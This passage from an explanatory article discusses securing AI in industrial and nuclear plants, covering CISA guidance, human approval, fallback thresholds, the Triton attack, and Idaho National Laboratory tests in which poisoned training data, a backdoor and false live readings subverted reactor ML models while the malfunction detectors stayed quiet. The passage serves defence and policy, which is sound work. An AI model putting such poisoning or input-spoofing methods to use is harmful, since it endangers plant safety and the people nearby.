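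One-way transfer protects the plant but not the data copied out of it. CISA warns that a central store of operational data can help attackers plan a more precise attack on the machinery. False sensor readings can also pass out of the plant and lead the AI to give bad advice. A person who trusts that advice may then make a harmful change that the intruder couldn't make directly.

### Advice that a person has to approve

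CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

This rule removes the AI's authority to act and probably much of its speed. Suppose an AI proposes a new furnace setting every ten seconds and an operator needs a minute to check one. The operator can approve at most one proposal in six, and each is a minute old when approved. If the benefit comes from many small adjustments, most of it is lost. However, a recommendation to replace a pump next month loses almost nothing by waiting a day for approval.

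The guidance allows a compromise. Where an AI changes control settings directly, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in. For example, an owner could let the AI set a furnace anywhere between 780 and 820°C but require a person's approval outside that range. If the whole range is safe, a hacked AI can waste fuel but can't overheat the furnace. The owner would also have to limit how fast the temperature changes, since rapid swings within the range might crack the lining.

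Approval protects the plant only if the operator can recognize bad advice. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a consultancy's research for the British nuclear regulator, separates failures that ordinary monitors or people can detect from outputs that are plausible but wrong. An intruder would aim for the second kind. If the operator's screen shows the same false readings that misled the AI, approval becomes a formality. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or what they can hear and feel at the machine.

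### When to switch back

CISA tells owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs are no longer accurate or safe enough. It doesn't suggest values for these thresholds, but it advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

Suppose a monitor checks the AI once a minute and wrongly finds a fault in 0.1% of checks. The plant would then switch to the fallback by mistake about 526 times a year. If there is one real attack in that year, operators will probably have stopped taking the switches seriously. The owner could require three bad results in a row before switching, which adds two minutes to the response. This would remove nearly all the false trips if the errors were independent, but a dirty sensor can easily produce three in a row.

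The AI may also be most useful in the unusual conditions that are most likely to set off the monitor. This too is an inference, from the fact that many such monitors detect readings that differ from normal operation.

An owner who plans to bypass or replace the AI has to maintain and test the older controllers, and can't redesign the plant around what the AI alone can do. Suppose an AI can safely run a chemical reactor at 98% of its pressure limit, but the older controller can take over safely only at 90% or below. That 90% limit works like the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture. The owner has to either stay within it and give up some of the AI's benefit, or buy a better fallback.

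Some of the preparation is inexpensive. CISA advises buyers to ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and to have contracts specify when AI features can be disabled and give the plant's operator control of the switch. Without such terms, an owner may discover during an attack that only the supplier can switch the AI off.

### Operators who no longer practise

A manual fallback also depends on people who can still use it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), warns that operators may stop watching an AI closely if it usually works well, and then they are no longer an effective backup.

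The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice but leaves them the emergencies, which need the most skill. A hack makes this worse because the operator may have to take over without warning and while some of the instruments show false values.

These are expert warnings, and none of the documents measures how fast the skill fades. But an owner doesn't need an exact figure, because regular practice reduces output very little. If an AI raises a factory's output by 5% and the staff run the factory without it for one eight-hour shift a month, the factory is without the AI for 1.1% of the time and loses about 0.05% of its output. Where manual running would be dangerous, operators can practise on a simulator, as reactor operators already do.

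Attacks on ordinary software show how disruptive an unprepared return to older methods can be. In March 2019, ransomware disabled computers across the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, and its plants switched to manual work where they could. The worst-hit division ran at about half its normal output in the first days, and some retired employees came back to help because they knew the older methods. After a ransomware attack in September 2025, staff at the Japanese brewer Asahi took orders by telephone and fax and processed them on paper. Neither case is known to have involved the loss of an AI function. An AI that only fine-tunes a process would probably be easier to do without than an entire ordering system, but one that had replaced experienced operators might not be.

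### Triton and the hacked safety system

Dangerous plants also have a separate safety system that shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017, intruders reached this system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton, was built to reprogram Triconex safety controllers. The attack did not involve AI, but an AI-run plant would depend on the same kind of equipment for protection if the AI failed.

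The safety system shut down part of the plant in June and again in August. The staff treated the first shutdown as an equipment fault and restarted while the intruders were still in the network. After the second, investigators found the malicious software. The security company FireEye reported that the controllers had gone to their fail-safe state because the programs on their redundant processors didn't match. FireEye thought that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

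The fail-safe design worked, but the plant lost production. If the intruders had made no mistake, the safety system might have failed to respond to a dangerous rise in pressure. Because a hacked safety system can either halt production or fail to act in an emergency, a plant that relies on a safety system to catch its AI's errors needs to protect that system more carefully than the AI.

Some of that protection would have had almost no downside. Triconex controllers have a physical key switch and accept new programs only when the key is in the programming position. At the Saudi plant, someone had left the key in that position. Turning it back doesn't slow the controller, but an engineer then has to walk over to it for every update.

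A safe first shutdown gives the staff time to look for an intruder, but a plant that loses money every hour is under pressure to restart.

### Attacks on a simulated AI-run reactor

Developers of small and advanced reactors want to run them remotely and with smaller crews, which would leave fewer people on site to take over. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has studied how attackers could exploit the machine learning this would require. For *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), it gave six attack scenarios to teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University. The scenarios included poisoned training data, a hidden backdoor and deceptive inputs to an access control system. Each team subverted a model, and some of the compromised models misidentified changes in a reactor's state.

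Spirito and Lamb (2023), in *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, went further and described tests of a more complete control system. A simulator stood in for a pressurized water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, and a real industrial controller passed its readings to the AI. The design gave the AI four jobs:

1. Detect malfunctions from 70 readings across the plant.
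2. Decide whether a steam generator, where the reactor's heat boils water to drive the turbine, is in a steady or a changing state.
3. Forecast the water flows and levels in that steam generator.
4. Choose what to do.

The researchers built models for the first three jobs but not the fourth. They made two versions of each model, one tuned by hand and one tuned automatically. The hand-tuned malfunction detector compresses the 70 readings into eight numbers, then tries to reconstruct the readings from those numbers. Because it was trained mostly on normal operation, it reconstructs unusual readings badly, and a large error signals a malfunction.

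In the main attack scenario, a contractor knows the system and can reach its network while the reactor is off for maintenance. The contractor changes the stored training data so that every reading of water flow into the steam generator equals the highest on record. When the AI is retrained before restart, it learns from the false data. The table shows the average error of its forecasts, for which the researchers give no unit.

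| Forecasting model | Reactor state | Error before attack | Error after attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | Changing power | 0.1992 | 5.0167 | 25-fold |
| Tuned automatically | Steady power | 0.0166 | 3.2476 | 196-fold |
| Tuned automatically | Changing power | 0.0138 | 7.1770 | 520-fold |

The automatically tuned model was the more accurate of the two before the attack but less accurate afterward. The malfunction detector and the model that recognizes steady operation hardly changed, so the AI would not have raised an alarm.

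The hand-tuned model predicted too little flow, which might make an AI pump in too much water and flood the steam generator. The other model predicted 210 kilograms per second too much, which might make the AI let the steam generator run dry. Neither happened in the experiment, because no module chose control actions. Spirito and Lamb expect that relief valves, emergency water supplies and the other steam generator would compensate. An attacker would also have to defeat safety systems to threaten the fuel. They think the most plausible outcome is that operators shut the reactor down and investigate.

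A conventional program might catch this attack earlier by comparing the AI's predicted flow with the flow the plant measures a moment later and rejecting a forecast that is off by 210 kilograms per second. This check would take almost no computing time, but the researchers didn't test it, and an intruder who could also falsify the live readings could hide the difference. Spirito and Lamb recommend keeping offline copies of models and training data, which would let the staff return to a clean version.

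The researchers also sent false live readings to the AI. A false valve position can make a healthy plant look faulty, which might lead the AI to shut down the reactor unnecessarily. They consider such attacks on live data the most urgent to prevent, because the tools for them are widely available. If the AI could only advise, the same false reading would put a wrong message on a screen, and the operators could check another instrument before acting.

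The researchers conclude that neither tuning method is inherently more secure, but a few attacks on one simulated reactor cannot establish that. The tests are better evidence that corrupted training data can ruin one model while the models meant to detect problems continue as normal.

### A safe stop with a price

A reactor trip, or scram, is a rapid shutdown. In a typical pressurized water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting power to the magnets drops the rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The trip is fail-safe in that a power failure also drops the rods. A hacked AI can't hold them up if the protection system works separately from it.

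Just after a trip, however, the fuel still gives off about 6–7% of the heat it produced at full power. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts, so the plant has to keep cooling the fuel. An intruder who can trip the reactor and disable the cooling is far more dangerous than one who can only trip it.

If a trip takes a reactor with an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts offline for two days, the plant loses 48,000 megawatt-hours of production, worth about $2.9 million at a hypothetical price of $60 per megawatt-hour. If an AI saves the owner $3 million a year, one induced trip cancels nearly all of that year's saving.

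Repeated trips can also reduce safety, because each one requires the protective equipment to work. If n is the number of times a year that the plant needs this equipment and q is the chance that it fails each time, dangerous failures occur about

n × q

times a year. With q at 1 in 10,000, one demand a year gives one expected failure in 10,000 years, and 20 demands a year give one in 500 years. No operator would leave a hacked AI in place through 20 trips, but the formula explains why regulators dislike unnecessary ones.

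An AI can cause reactor trips without controlling the reactor. In an example from CNSC, ONR and NRC, an AI analyses the turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and the reactor trips with it. An intruder who altered the AI's recommendations could cause the same trips months later, when the cause would be hard to trace.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the AI

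Reactor protection systems commonly use four separate measuring channels and shut the reactor down when any two of them indicate danger. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm over some period and a 1% chance of missing a real danger, and that these errors are independent. The chance that at least two channels raise a false alarm is then about 0.06%. The system fails to respond to a real danger only if at least three channels miss it, and the chance of that is about 0.0004%. Voting therefore reduces both kinds of error, but it requires four sets of equipment.

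How well redundant channels protect against an intruder depends on how different they are. An attacker who controls two of the four channels can cause a trip, and one who controls three can prevent it. If all four run the same software, one flaw may let an attacker take over all of them. Nuclear engineers therefore want diversity as well as redundancy, for example a second protection system that uses different technology.

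Engineers currently have no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, so the nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC say the plant's design may have to provide the reliability that engineers can't demonstrate for the AI. They suggest putting the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to prevent harm from unexpected failures, and using conventional systems to limit what the AI can output. If every permitted output is safe, it matters much less why the AI tries to produce an unsafe one. This approach also suits hacking, because nobody can estimate the probability of an attack with much confidence either.

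Adelard describes an AI that can trip the reactor, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. If the AI can only add trips and never block one, hacking it can't weaken the conventional protection. But its false trips cause outages, so it has to be fairly reliable to be worth having. If a plant's conventional system is robust, the extra protection might easily be worth less than the electricity lost to false trips.

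### What nuclear regulators have said

The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC sets out principles, not requirements or formal guidance. It sorts uses of AI by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. A system like the one in the Idaho tests would probably rank high on both if it controlled a real reactor. For such uses, the AI has to work properly or sturdier systems have to make up for its failures, because people may not have time to check its output.

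In October 2024, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though clearer guidance might help in some areas. Its later work with the French and German authorities concerns software that analyses written reports, such as descriptions of past incidents. That work is useful for inspectors but has little bearing on AI that controls plant equipment such as valves.

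The British nuclear regulator, ONR, has worked with industry on two examples of using AI to interpret images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) finds no fundamental reason why these uses would conflict with existing rules, though it is not a formal regulatory position. It also notes that there are only a few cases of AI in operation at nuclear plants worldwide, particularly for safety-related functions. There is therefore almost no experience yet to show how often an AI in a reactor fails or how well staff manage without it.

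*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency in which participants considered using AI to detect anomalies in live plant data and to justify running a plant closer to its limits. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physical models. They thought being able to explain the AI's reasoning would not be enough for high-stakes uses. This seems right for hacking in particular, since an intruder who controls the AI may be able to falsify the explanation too.

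Adelard recommends developing methods for AI with limited control before attempting full autonomy, and expects more complex uses to take 3 to 10 years of research. It also warns that restrictions can be so strict that the AI offers no advantage over conventional equipment. For a reactor, this may often be the right result. An AI that predicts when a pump will wear out can be offline for a week with little harm, and it keeps most of its value under restrictions such as one-way data transfer and human approval. An AI that controls the flow of water to a steam generator would lose most of its purpose under the same restrictions, and conventional controllers already do that job.
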